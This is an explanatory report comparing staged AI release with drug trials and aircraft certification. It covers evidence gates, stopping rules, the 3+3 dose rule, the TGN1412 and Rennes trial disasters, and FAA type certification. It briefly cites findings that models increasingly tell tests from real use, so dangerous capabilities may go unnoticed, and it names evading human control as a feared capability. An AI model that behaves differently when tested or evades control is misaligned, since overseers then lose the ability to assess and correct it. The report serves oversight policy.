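# Drug Trials and Aircraft Certification as Models for Releasing AI in Stages

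## What is staged AI deployment, and why compare it with drug trials and aircraft certification?

Staged AI deployment means giving a new AI model to a few people first, or switching on only some of its functions, and widening access later. AI developers have released models this way since at least 2019. Drug regulators and aviation authorities oversee a much older version of this practice. A drug company tests a new medicine on small groups of volunteers, then on larger groups of patients, and may sell it only once a regulator has accepted the results. An aircraft maker may not put a new airliner into passenger service until an authority has found that the design meets its safety standards. In both industries, the number of people at risk grows as evidence about the product accumulates, and someone other than the maker has a say in whether it grows. People disagree about how closely AI releases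 resemble this process and how closely they should.

### Frontier models and their first users

The dispute concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, generating images or programming, whereas older AI systems mostly did one thing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model more narrowly, as a highly capable model, trained on broad data, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples include helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control. Nobody can reliably predict which model will have such a capability, so a developer that releases a frontier model does not know exactly what it is releasing. The paper therefore advises regulators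 to assume that the next generation of models might have dangerous capabilities.

Developers usually use such a model themselves before customers can. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work, before or without public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and think that some may never be released.

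Internal deployment differs from public release in more than the number of users. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Those versions may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as reading the company's private code or starting to train another model. Exposure here means both how many people or systems a product can affect and how much it may do to them, so the number of users alone is a poor measure of it. Five hundred engineers whose model can alter live company systems may represent more exposure than fifty thousand people chatting with a restricted version.

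Outsiders also see far less of internal use than of a public release, which leads to user reports, press coverage and independent research whether or not the company likes it. They learn about internal use only what the company decides to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicine, where companies must submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing, well before the drug reaches the market.

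### Staged release and iterative deployment

Staged release means first giving access to a few users or to limited functions, then expanding that access. The 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says the time between stages is for monitoring misuse and researching possible harms. Its main example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages over nine months in 2019, publishing a different size of the model at each of the four stages. A developer can also release a single model in stages by changing who may use it or what it may do for them. There is no standard interval between stages, but the paper estimates that serious research on social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

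Iterative deployment is a broader strategy that covers a series of models. A developer releases successive AI systems in small steps and learns from their use, which is meant to reveal problems while they are still easy to fix. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. If so, developers would learn little from today's systems and could at best rehearse by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now says this is why it was initially reluctant to release GPT-2. It has since come to expect a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, each system is similar enough to the next that experience with one helps make the next safer, and society has time to adjust.

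The argument for staged deployment depends heavily on how similar successive systems are. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The argument also holds only if faults show up in use, where someone is looking for them, and if people can recover from the harm done at a small step.

There is some evidence that limited use can reveal problems before wider release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from those failures, and then restored limited access. However, OpenAI is the only source for this account, and it also judged whether its own fix was good enough. *International AI Safety Report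 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a more independent reason to expect such cases. It finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. This makes evidence from use more valuable, but it also makes any decision to begin use less trustworthy, since that decision has to rest on the tests.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's statement on other grounds. He argued, as Fortune (2025) reported, that it tips OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about the burden of proof, which makes drug trials and aircraft certification useful comparisons. Drug developers also learn by exposing people to something whose effects nobody fully knows, but a drug trial differs from iterative deployment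 in how much the company must show before each expansion and whom it must convince.

### Six features to compare

This report uses six features of drug and aircraft regulation to assess AI releases. Driver licensing is a familiar example that has all six, though the details vary by country.

| Feature | Meaning | In driver licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of exposure | The product reaches more people, or gains more permissions, in increments of a definite size. | A learner drives with a supervisor, then alone, and in some places only later at night or with young passengers. |
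| Evidence gates | Points at which exposure may grow only if the developer has produced stated evidence. | Nobody drives alone before passing a theory test and a road test. |
| Stopping rules | Criteria, fixed in advance, for which results end or pause a trial or release. | One dangerous fault means a failed road test, however good the rest of the drive. |
| Independent review | People with no stake in a favourable answer examine the evidence. | The examiner is not the instructor whom the learner pays. |
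| Post-market surveillance | The collection of evidence about harm after the product is on sale. | Police and insurers record offences and crashes for as long as the person drives. |
| Power to withdraw | Someone has both the authority and the practical means to restrict the product or take it back. | A court or licensing authority suspends the licence. |

An evidence gate keeps exposure at its current level until there is favorable evidence, while a stopping rule reduces exposure when there is unfavorable evidence. The stopping rule has to be set in advance because a company with a launch date can usually find some reason why a bad result does not count.

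The power to withdraw an AI model depends on engineering as well as law. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Once other people have copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no order can recall them all. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days in.

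Proposals for AI have covered part of this list for some time. Anderljung and colleagues suggested four minimum standards: risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. These correspond to gates, review and surveillance, and they also discuss enforcement powers for a supervisory authority. The four standards do not include a criterion set in advance for halting a release already under way. In practice, most risk management in the field is still voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues, who count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

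### A hypothetical model with three audiences

Suppose a company has trained a new assistant, Model H, which answers questions, writes software and, with the user's permission, operates the user's computer. The company hosts Model H and can cut off access. The company plans to offer it to 1,000 people, then to 100,000, then to 100 million. The last figure is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week.

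Some arithmetic shows how much the intermediate step helps. Suppose the first 1,000 users finish their trial and none of them has suffered a particular serious harm, such as losing all their files. If the true rate of that harm is *p* per user, the chance that *n* users all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean record among 1,000 users is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 300 people harmed among 100,000 users. A clean record among 100,000 users lowers that limit to about 3 in 100,000, or 3,000 people among 100 million. If the company had gone straight from 1,000 users to 100 million, the limit would have been 300,000 people.

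After a spotless record at one stage, the number of people still at risk in the next could be as high as about three times the next audience divided by the present one. This ceiling depends on the ratio between the two audiences, so adding a step in the middle lowers it at each step, even if the final audience stays the same.

However, this calculation makes Model H look safer than it may be. It assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, that somebody notices each harm, and that harm falls on one user at a time. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk in the ordinary way, as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. If one user in 100 million could use Model H to cause a mass killing, a clean record among 100,000 people would provide almost no reassurance.

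So what should the company have to know before each step?

Before the first 1,000 people get access, the evidence can come only from tests and internal use. By then, the company should know the most dangerous things Model H can do, whether its safeguards hold when skilled testers attack them, and what the model did when staff gave it real work. The company should also have tested the logs and the off switch, since it would learn very little from a small trial that nobody could observe or interrupt.

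Before the company expands access to Model H from 1,000 people to 100,000, it should know what went wrong in the first group, how often, and whether its fixes worked. It also needs some reason to think that the next 99,000 people will be similar to the first 1,000 and have similar purposes, which may well not be true if the first group were invited enthusiasts. And it should have written down, before looking at the results, which results would keep access at 1,000.

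Expanding to 100 million users raises harder problems. Rare harms will occur many times, and the users will include people who want to misuse the model and were not invited to the trial. If the company has changed Model H since it gathered the evidence, it has to show that the evidence still applies. Withdrawing the model also gets harder once businesses depend on it, even if the company can still switch it off.

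None of this settles how much risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues call that judgement arguably the most difficult step in the safety engineering of such models, because it is partly moral. Engineers in mature fields can sometimes look up a threshold in an approved technical standard, but no such threshold exists for Model H. A risk to 300 people is also far more serious if the harm is an emptied bank account than if it is a bad recipe.

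### Who compares AI with drugs and aircraft

People have reached for the comparison with different aims. *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, from 2021, applies the sequence of trials to *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021)

One paper makes the comparison for its own field, AI tools for cybersecurity, in the hope of making those tools more reliable. Stix and colleagues considered new drugs and experimental aircraft among other hazardous products, but focused on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they judged closer to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm can spread. That choice is a reason for caution about using drug trials and aircraft certification as models. The AI Now Institute (2024) draws lessons from the FDA but does not treat it as a road map.

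Some of the strongest endorsements come from inside the AI field. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls for frontier models to be tested and audited as airplanes are, with release "blocked or reversed" if they fall short. Yet in the same essay, he complains that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, says that companies should at the very least have to convince a regulator, as drug makers must, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

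Within a few months of 2026, White House advisers both made and rejected the comparison between AI vetting and drug approval. In spring, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, likened a plan for vetting AI models to drug approval. In May, President Trump called off signing the executive order that contained the plan, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, argued that this decision invalidated the comparison, since the FDA does not shelve its approval rules because they might inconvenience drug makers. He saw a more fundamental difference in the choice of regulator, because the draft order gave the testing of models to the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, and left civilian agencies to help define which models it covered. By July, another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan,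 had promised that "There will not be an FDA for AI" in an interview reported in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*.

Critics disagree about whether the problem lies with AI practice or with the drug-trial model. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) faults AI practice because drug makers run trials under an outside framework, while AI companies largely judge themselves. A commentator at AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that AI models are not drugs and that the FDA's method suits them badly. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that developers have withheld models and then released them without anyone knowing what would make a model safe enough. Cato is arguing against government vetting, but someone who wants evidence required before each stage of release could make the same complaint.

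Drug and aircraft regulation has also failed, sometimes by being too slow and sometimes by being too lenient. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and cites expert estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. The essay is a polemic against vetting and counts only the harm from waiting. Regulators have also let dangerous products through. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months while the model was certified.

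## How do drug trials tie each increase in exposure to evidence?

In drug trials, a company normally gives the drug to each larger group of people only after it has results from the previous group. For the first group, it relies on laboratory and animal studies to judge the drug's safety.

### Before the first volunteer

Companies use laboratory and animal studies to estimate how much of a drug the first person can safely take. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes how companies in the EU should do this. Toxicologists find the highest dose at which animals show no harmful effect, then estimate the human dose that would produce the same exposure. They reduce that dose by a safety factor, which should reflect how novel the drug is and how well the animal results are likely to apply to people. The agency also wants companies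 to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in humans. This can be the better starting dose when the animal results may not apply to people.

Animal results may not carry over to humans because a drug's target in the body can differ between species or set off different reactions in them. The more specific a drug is to humans, the less can be learned from animal tests. Since testing more animals of an unsuitable species would not help, the agency calls for a more cautious human trial.

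In the US, the company then files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency clears it early, unless the agency blocks it with a "clinical hold". A first trial, which puts a few dozen people at risk, can therefore start without the FDA's explicit approval, but the company needs that approval before it can sell the drug to millions.

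The FDA's review also broadens as trials grow. In every phase it aims to protect participants' safety and rights, and in Phases 2 and 3 it also looks at scientific quality, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General principles of the IND submission* (2011). A plan that is clearly too badly designed to meet its own objectives is a ground for halting a Phase 2 or 3 trial but not a Phase 1 trial. FDA's *New drug, antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* records the objection to this distinction that nobody can judge whether a study is safe without asking whether it makes scientific sense. Other commenters wanted the FDA to drop the design test for all phases. The compromise is defensible because a badly designed trial of 3,000 people puts far more of them at risk for nothing than one of 30.

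### What each phase is for

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation* gives the purpose and usual size of each phase. The last column below uses the rule of three from the Model H example to show how common a serious harm could still be if no participant suffered it, assuming they all took the drug.

| Phase | Main question | Usual number of people | Harm rate that a clean record cannot rule out |
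|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate, and what does the body do with the drug? | 20 to 80 | About 14% with 20 people, 4% with 80 |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work against this disease, and what are the common short-term side effects? | Up to several hundred | About 1% with 300 people |
| 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks, and what should doctors be told? | Several hundred to several thousand | About 0.1% with 3,000 people |

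Each phase tests something different. A Phase 1 trial can succeed even if the drug cures nobody, because its purpose is to learn enough about how the drug behaves in the body to design a sound Phase 2 trial. Many Phase 1 volunteers are healthy, although the FDA notes that cancer drugs are given to patients with that type of cancer from the start. Phase 3 requires preliminary evidence that the drug works, because only that can justify giving it to thousands of people.

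A release plan based only on the number of users would not require evidence that the product helps them. If few of Model H's first 1,000 users came to harm, its developer would have completed something like Phase 1 of a drug trial. A drug company at that point would still have to show that its drug benefits patients.

One application can cover several phases of drug trials, and the phases may overlap. A company decides for itself whether its Phase 1 results are good enough to move to Phase 2. It does not need a new licence, but it sends the FDA the plan for the next trial, which the agency can put on hold. It needs the FDA's explicit approval only at the end, before it can sell the drug.

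Exposure increases most at approval, from a few thousand people to perhaps millions, so regulators keep collecting evidence afterward, sometimes through further studies known as Phase 4.

### Raising the dose three patients at a time

Within Phase 1, exposure grows both because more people take the drug and because later volunteers take higher doses. Cancer researchers have a simple rule for deciding when to raise the dose, called the "3+3" design. It depends on the number of dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects serious enough to disrupt a patient's normal life and need treatment. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) traces the design to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972.

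Doctors treat three patients at the starting dose, one at a time and at least a week apart. What they do next depends on the count:

- If none of the three has a severe reaction, the next three patients get a higher dose.
- If one of them does, three more patients take the same dose. The dose may rise only if none of these three has a severe reaction.
- If two or more patients at a dose have severe reactions, escalation stops. In a common variant, doctors then go back and test a lower dose.

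The chance that a dose passes follows from the true rate of severe reactions, *p*. All three patients escape a reaction with probability (1 − *p*)³. Exactly one of them has a reaction with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and the next three must then all escape, which again has probability (1 − *p*)³. The chance of escalating is therefore

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues (2017), in *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, published these probabilities for their own trial:

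| True rate of severe reactions | Chance of seeing none in three patients | Chance of raising the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 91% |
| 30% | 34% | 49% |
| 50% | 13% | 17% |
| 70% | 3% | 3% |

The rule is good at catching very dangerous doses but poor at telling moderately dangerous ones apart. A dose that severely harms 30% of patients has about a 50% chance of passing, and one that harms half of patients still passes about one time in six.

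Inferring the true rate of severe reactions from the observed results is just as uncertain. If one of three patients has a severe reaction, the best estimate of the rate is 33%, but Jaki and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 90.6%. Seeing no reactions among three patients is hardly more informative. According to *AplusB*, a paper on software for evaluating such designs, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 71%.

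Trials can base a decision about human safety on so little evidence partly because a wrong decision to escalate exposes only three more patients, or at most six, before doctors look again. The rule also applies at every dose, so a drug has to keep passing. If three successive doses have true reaction rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, the chance that the trial climbs past all of them is 0.91 × 0.49 × 0.17, or about 8%, even though each check is weak on its own. The patients are also usually people with advanced cancer for whom other treatments have failed, which changes what risk is reasonable. None of these conditions holds for a product that goes straight from a small trial to the general public.

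Chow and colleagues applied this rule in a trial that combined a cancer drug, pazopanib, with radioactive iodine in patients with thyroid cancer. They planned to raise the radiation dose in steps. The first patient developed an irregular heartbeat and severe fatigue, so the team enrolled six patients at that dose instead of three. Three of the six had serious side effects. Recruitment was also slow, taking more than two years for six patients, and the team abandoned the combination without testing a higher dose.

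The 3+3 rule also tends to be too cautious. In one of *AplusB*'s examples, four doses have true reaction rates of 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%, and the rule has a 50% chance of choosing the second. Later patients could get a weaker treatment than they could have tolerated. Jaki and colleagues conclude that nobody should recommend such rules any longer. They prefer Bayesian designs, which begin with an estimate of how risk rises with dose and update it after each result, using evidence from every dose, not just the current one. In one comparison they cite, Bayesian designs treated 55% of patients at the best dose, against 35% under 3+3.

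Researchers have been slow to switch from 3+3. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, found that about 74% of the cancer trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022 still used it. Its simplicity is probably a large part of its appeal, since a doctor can apply the rule without a statistician and anyone can check afterwards whether the team followed it.

### TGN1412 and the case for waiting

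Testing a drug on a small group protects people only if researchers leave enough time between one person's dose and the next to learn from the first. On 13 March 2006, a trial at a private research unit in a London hospital showed the danger of not leaving that time. It was the first to give humans TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. The starting dose looked cautious because it was one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Global report people problems*.

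Eight healthy men took part. Six received the drug and two received a placebo, with infusions starting ten minutes apart. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later treated the six men, describes what followed. Severe headaches began between 50 and 90 minutes after infusion. Fever, vomiting and falling blood pressure followed as the men's immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All of them survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

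Eight infusions at ten-minute intervals take 70 minutes to start. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, by which time most of the men had received theirs. No stopping rule could have helped, because no symptom had yet appeared to trigger it. All six men showed a reaction within 90 minutes, so even a two-hour gap might have limited the injuries to one person. The unit sent blood samples to an outside laboratory eight hours after infusion, as the protocol required, and did not have the results while doctors were deciding what to do.

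Bird, Bailey and colleagues point out in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that the UK regulator and an ethics committee had reviewed this trial beforehand and permitted the ten-minute interval. The company had listed this kind of immune reaction as a possible serious side effect but presumed it was unlikely.

PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* reported that a UK expert group afterwards recommended giving such drugs to one volunteer at a time. A working party of the Royal Statistical Society (2007) wanted every trial plan to justify the interval between volunteers. Bird and colleagues, who all sat on that working party, complain that the European guidance was then weakened on this point during consultation.

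Ten years after TGN1412, a trial in Rennes, France, repeated part of the mistake. The research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme, on healthy volunteers. It dosed two volunteers 24 hours before the rest of their group only at the lowest dose. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg before a later group began taking 50 mg every day. On the fifth day, one man in that group went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the others their sixth dose. The first man died a week later, and the five other men in the group who had taken the drug also went to hospital, one as a precaution.

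Bird and colleagues compared the approved plan with what Biotrial did. Staff were supposed to choose each repeated dose after evaluating the "available" measurements of how much drug had built up in earlier volunteers' blood, but those measurements lagged two groups behind. Staff therefore decided to give 50 mg a day based on measurements from the group taking 10 mg, because the results from the 20 mg group could not have arrived in time. The plan also allowed escalation to continue unless at least four volunteers had the same severe reaction to the drug, although only six people in each group received it.

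The European Medicines Agency's current guidance, in effect since February 2018, deals with most of these failures. In each group, one person should receive the active drug first, with at most one other person receiving a placebo at the same time. Researchers then wait and review all the data from that pair before dosing the rest. They must also review each group's data before starting the next group. The company must state in advance the largest dose increase and the highest exposure it will allow. It may lengthen a review during the trial, but it needs formal approval to shorten one. The agency still accepts trials without dosing one volunteer ahead of the others, provided the company can give a scientific reason.

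### Control groups and registration

By Phase 2, the company needs to know whether the drug works, and it can't learn this reliably by watching only patients who take it. Many people recover without treatment, and some feel better because they believe they have been treated. If 70% of patients recover on a new drug, the company still needs to know how many would have recovered without it.

Most later trials therefore include a control group, which takes either an inactive placebo or an existing treatment. A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to the patients who seemed strong enough for it, and those patients would do better whatever they took. Random assignment tends to balance the groups even on characteristics that nobody measured. Many trials also hide the assignment from patients and doctors, so that hopes for the drug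 do not bias their reports.

One reason Phase 3 trials are so large is that reliable comparisons need many patients. Suppose 70% of patients recover on the drug and 60% on placebo. With 20 people in each group, the expected result is 14 recoveries against 12, a gap that chance could easily produce even if the drug did nothing. With 500 in each group, it is 350 against 300. The uncertainty in the difference, measured as a standard error, falls from 15 percentage points to 3, so chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap.

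A control group also limits exposure. If a trial of 1,000 people assigns half of them to placebo, only 500 take the new drug, and researchers can compare their outcomes with those of the other 500. A company that gives a product to everyone at once neither limits exposure nor keeps a comparison group. It can count complaints, but it can't check them against the experience of similar people who don't use the product.

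Even a sound trial can mislead if outsiders see only some of the results. If a useless drug goes through ten trials, each with a 5% chance of a falsely positive result, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that published that trial and withheld the other nine would appear to have good evidence that the drug works. Researchers can create the same problem within a single trial by measuring ten outcomes and reporting only the one that improved.

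Advance registration makes selective reporting much harder. Before enrolling anyone, researchers enter the trial in a public database, along with the main outcome they plan to measure. Anyone can then see that the trial took place, ask for missing results, and notice if the main outcome has changed. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law made it compulsory for most trials after Phase 1. Researchers can still ignore what they registered and report selectively, but others can use the record to catch them.

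### Accelerated approval

Patients with a fatal disease and no good treatment may die waiting for a full Phase 3 result. Since 1992, the FDA has therefore been able to grant accelerated approval to some drugs for serious conditions, based on their effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, that measure might be tumour shrinkage, which doctors can see within months, instead of longer survival, which may take years to establish. The company can then start selling the drug, but it must still run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial doesn't show the benefit.

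This is the part of drug regulation most like iterative deployment, because wide use begins while an important question is still open. But everyone knows what that question is before the first sale, and the company has a legal duty to answer it. A developer that releases an AI model to learn from its use does not have to say beforehand what it expects to learn, or what result would count against the model.

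The duty to run a confirmatory trial can take years to have an effect. Once a drug is on sale, the company earns money whether or not it finishes the trial quickly, and patients have little reason to join a study in which they might get a placebo. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company still has a strong reason to start it.

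### How many drugs fail

Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Phase 1, which tests only whether people can tolerate the drug, is the easiest to pass. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs go on to Phase 2. These figures imply that only about one in seven drugs that pass Phase 1 wins approval. Phase 2 usually eliminates the most drugs because it is the first serious test of whether a drug works.

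These failures are good evidence that the trials are more than a formality. By the time a drug is tested in patients, its maker has spent years on it, has promising laboratory results and badly wants to continue, yet companies regularly give up on such drugs. They usually do so without an order from the FDA, but the regulator still influences the decision, because a company has little reason to pay for a large Phase 3 trial if it expects the results to fall short of what the FDA will demand.

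A high failure rate is weaker evidence that trials reject the right drugs. Trials that rejected drugs at random would also have a high failure rate, and the 3+3 rule comes close to rejecting doses of middling risk at random. Companies also drop drugs for reasons unrelated to safety or benefit, such as a market that looks too small or a competitor that launched first.

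## How is an aircraft certified, and how do its permissions widen with experience?

A drug company learns how safe its product is largely by giving it to more and more people. An aircraft maker has to learn most of this before its aircraft carries passengers, so it relies on engineering analysis and tests with professional crews. Regulators can later let an aircraft do more as its service record improves. Since 1985, for example, they have let twin-engined airliners fly much further from the nearest airport as engines have become more reliable.

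### From application to type certificate

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the procedure. A company that wants to sell a new twin-engined airliner must normally meet the safety standards in force on the day it applies. The application lasts five years, and a company that takes longer may have to meet newer standards, so it cannot apply early and rely on old rules indefinitely.

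When existing standards don't cover a new technology, the FAA writes "special conditions" for that aircraft, which must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. This works best when only one part of the aircraft is unfamiliar, because regulators can use the rest of the rulebook to judge how safe that part needs to be. For Model H, a regulator would have to write nearly all of the conditions from scratch.

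The company must show that its design meets every requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and certify compliance in writing. The FAA describes the methods it accepts in guidance documents called advisory circulars. A company may propose other methods, though it would be wise to get the FAA's agreement before paying for the tests. The FAA can also inspect the aircraft and run its own tests, and it delegates some of this work. It must also find that no feature of the aircraft makes it unsafe, even if the design meets all the written standards.

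Before the FAA's flight tests, the company must show that the structure meets the rules, finish the necessary ground tests, and report the results of its own flights. It must also show that the test aircraft matches the design. It may not change the aircraft between that check and the FAA's tests without the FAA's permission, since the evidence would then apply to a different aircraft.

Test crews widen an aircraft's speed and altitude limits gradually. Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, explains the method in an op-ed for Breaking Defense. Crews first taxi at low speed, then at high speed. The first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit of the airfield and a landing. Later flights move outward from the conditions in which engineers most trust their predictions, towards the design's highest and lowest speeds and greatest altitudes. Engineers call this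 "envelope expansion", and its results set the limits for ordinary pilots.

O'Connor thinks AI developers should do something similar, but he expects it to be harder. An AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and the same input can produce different outputs. Test crews can also proceed in order of speed, because an aircraft that handles well at 300 knots will probably handle much the same at 310, but two requests to Model H that differ by a few words may lead to very different behaviour.

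The company must stop flight testing if its test pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required flight, or if it finds a fault that would make further testing too dangerous or the results meaningless. It may resume only after showing that it has taken corrective action. The tests must also include at least 150 hours of flying to check that the aircraft works reliably, or 300 hours if its turbine engines are of a type new to certified aircraft.

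If the evidence is good enough, the FAA issues a type certificate, which covers the design and its operating limits. The certificate has no fixed expiry date, but the FAA can suspend or revoke it. The company then needs a production approval, which allows it to build the design under an approved quality system. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is in a safe condition.

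Like drug approval, a type certificate greatly increases exposure, from a few test crews to potentially millions of passengers. As a smaller step beforehand, an experienced manufacturer can get a provisional certificate for an airliner after flying a prototype for at least 100 hours, while official flight tests are still under way. It lasts 12 months and comes with operating restrictions.

### One failure in a billion hours

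Regulators accept that parts of an aircraft will fail, but the worse the consequences, the rarer a failure has to be. An advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the scale for aircraft systems:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerated probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
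| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness shows how to derive the last figure from an overall accident rate. It starts with a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in every 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing the target equally means each failure must cause less than one accident per billion flight hours. The 100 is a round assumption, not a count for any particular aircraft.

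No flight-test programme could confirm such a low rate, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. By the rule of three, after 300 hours without a particular failure, engineers can conclude only that it probably happens less than once in 100 hours, a bound ten million times the limit. Even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would accumulate only 90 million hours.

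Manufacturers therefore have to argue from the design. The FAA tells them to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. Only a combination of failures should endanger the aircraft. Suppose it has two independent systems, either of which can keep it flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. Engineers can realistically measure each system's failure rate, though they could never measure the combined rate directly.

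This calculation depends on the two systems failing independently. If one in every 1,000 failures of the first system has a cause that also disables the second, such as a fire or the failure of a shared power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 100 million. That is ten times the limit, and the backup's reliability hardly affects it. Designers therefore keep such systems apart so that one failure does not cause another. The FAA also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, and wants calculations to supplement engineering judgement. People's reactions are another source of error. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of certain failures and of how quickly pilots respond to them.

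Software is hard to fit into this scheme because it does not wear out. A programming error is in every copy from the start, so two computers running the same program may fail at the same moment. For complex systems, the FAA therefore also looks at how the company developed them, including how it set the requirements and checked the finished system against them. This "development assurance" gives some confidence that the company has found its mistakes, but it does not directly measure how often the system will fail.

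### How twin-engined airliners earned longer routes

An airliner with two engines can fly safely on one, but if an engine stops over an ocean, the other has to keep running until the aircraft reaches an airport. To reduce this risk, regulators limit how far the aircraft may be from an airport, measured in minutes of flying on one engine in still air. The rules for going beyond the basic limit are called ETOPS, which now stands for "extended operations". They originally applied only to twin-engined aircraft.

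The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the limit on how far an aircraft may fly from an airport to 1936, when airlines flying aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along a route. In 1953 the limit became 60 minutes' flying time from an airport for aircraft with two or three engines, and in 1964 the FAA exempted those with three. The first exceptions for twin-engine aircraft came in 1977 and allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean. As jet engines became more reliable, airlines asked for longer limits, particularly so that twin-engine aircraft could cross the Atlantic.

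The FAA responded with a series of longer limits, each with conditions. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes the system as it stood by then and turned it into regulation. The limits later rose to as much as 330 minutes. AINonline's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011) reports that airlines buying that option first had to fly for a year with a 240-minute limit. The table gives the main steps. Its airline requirements for 120 to 207 minutes are those that applied before the 2007 regulation.

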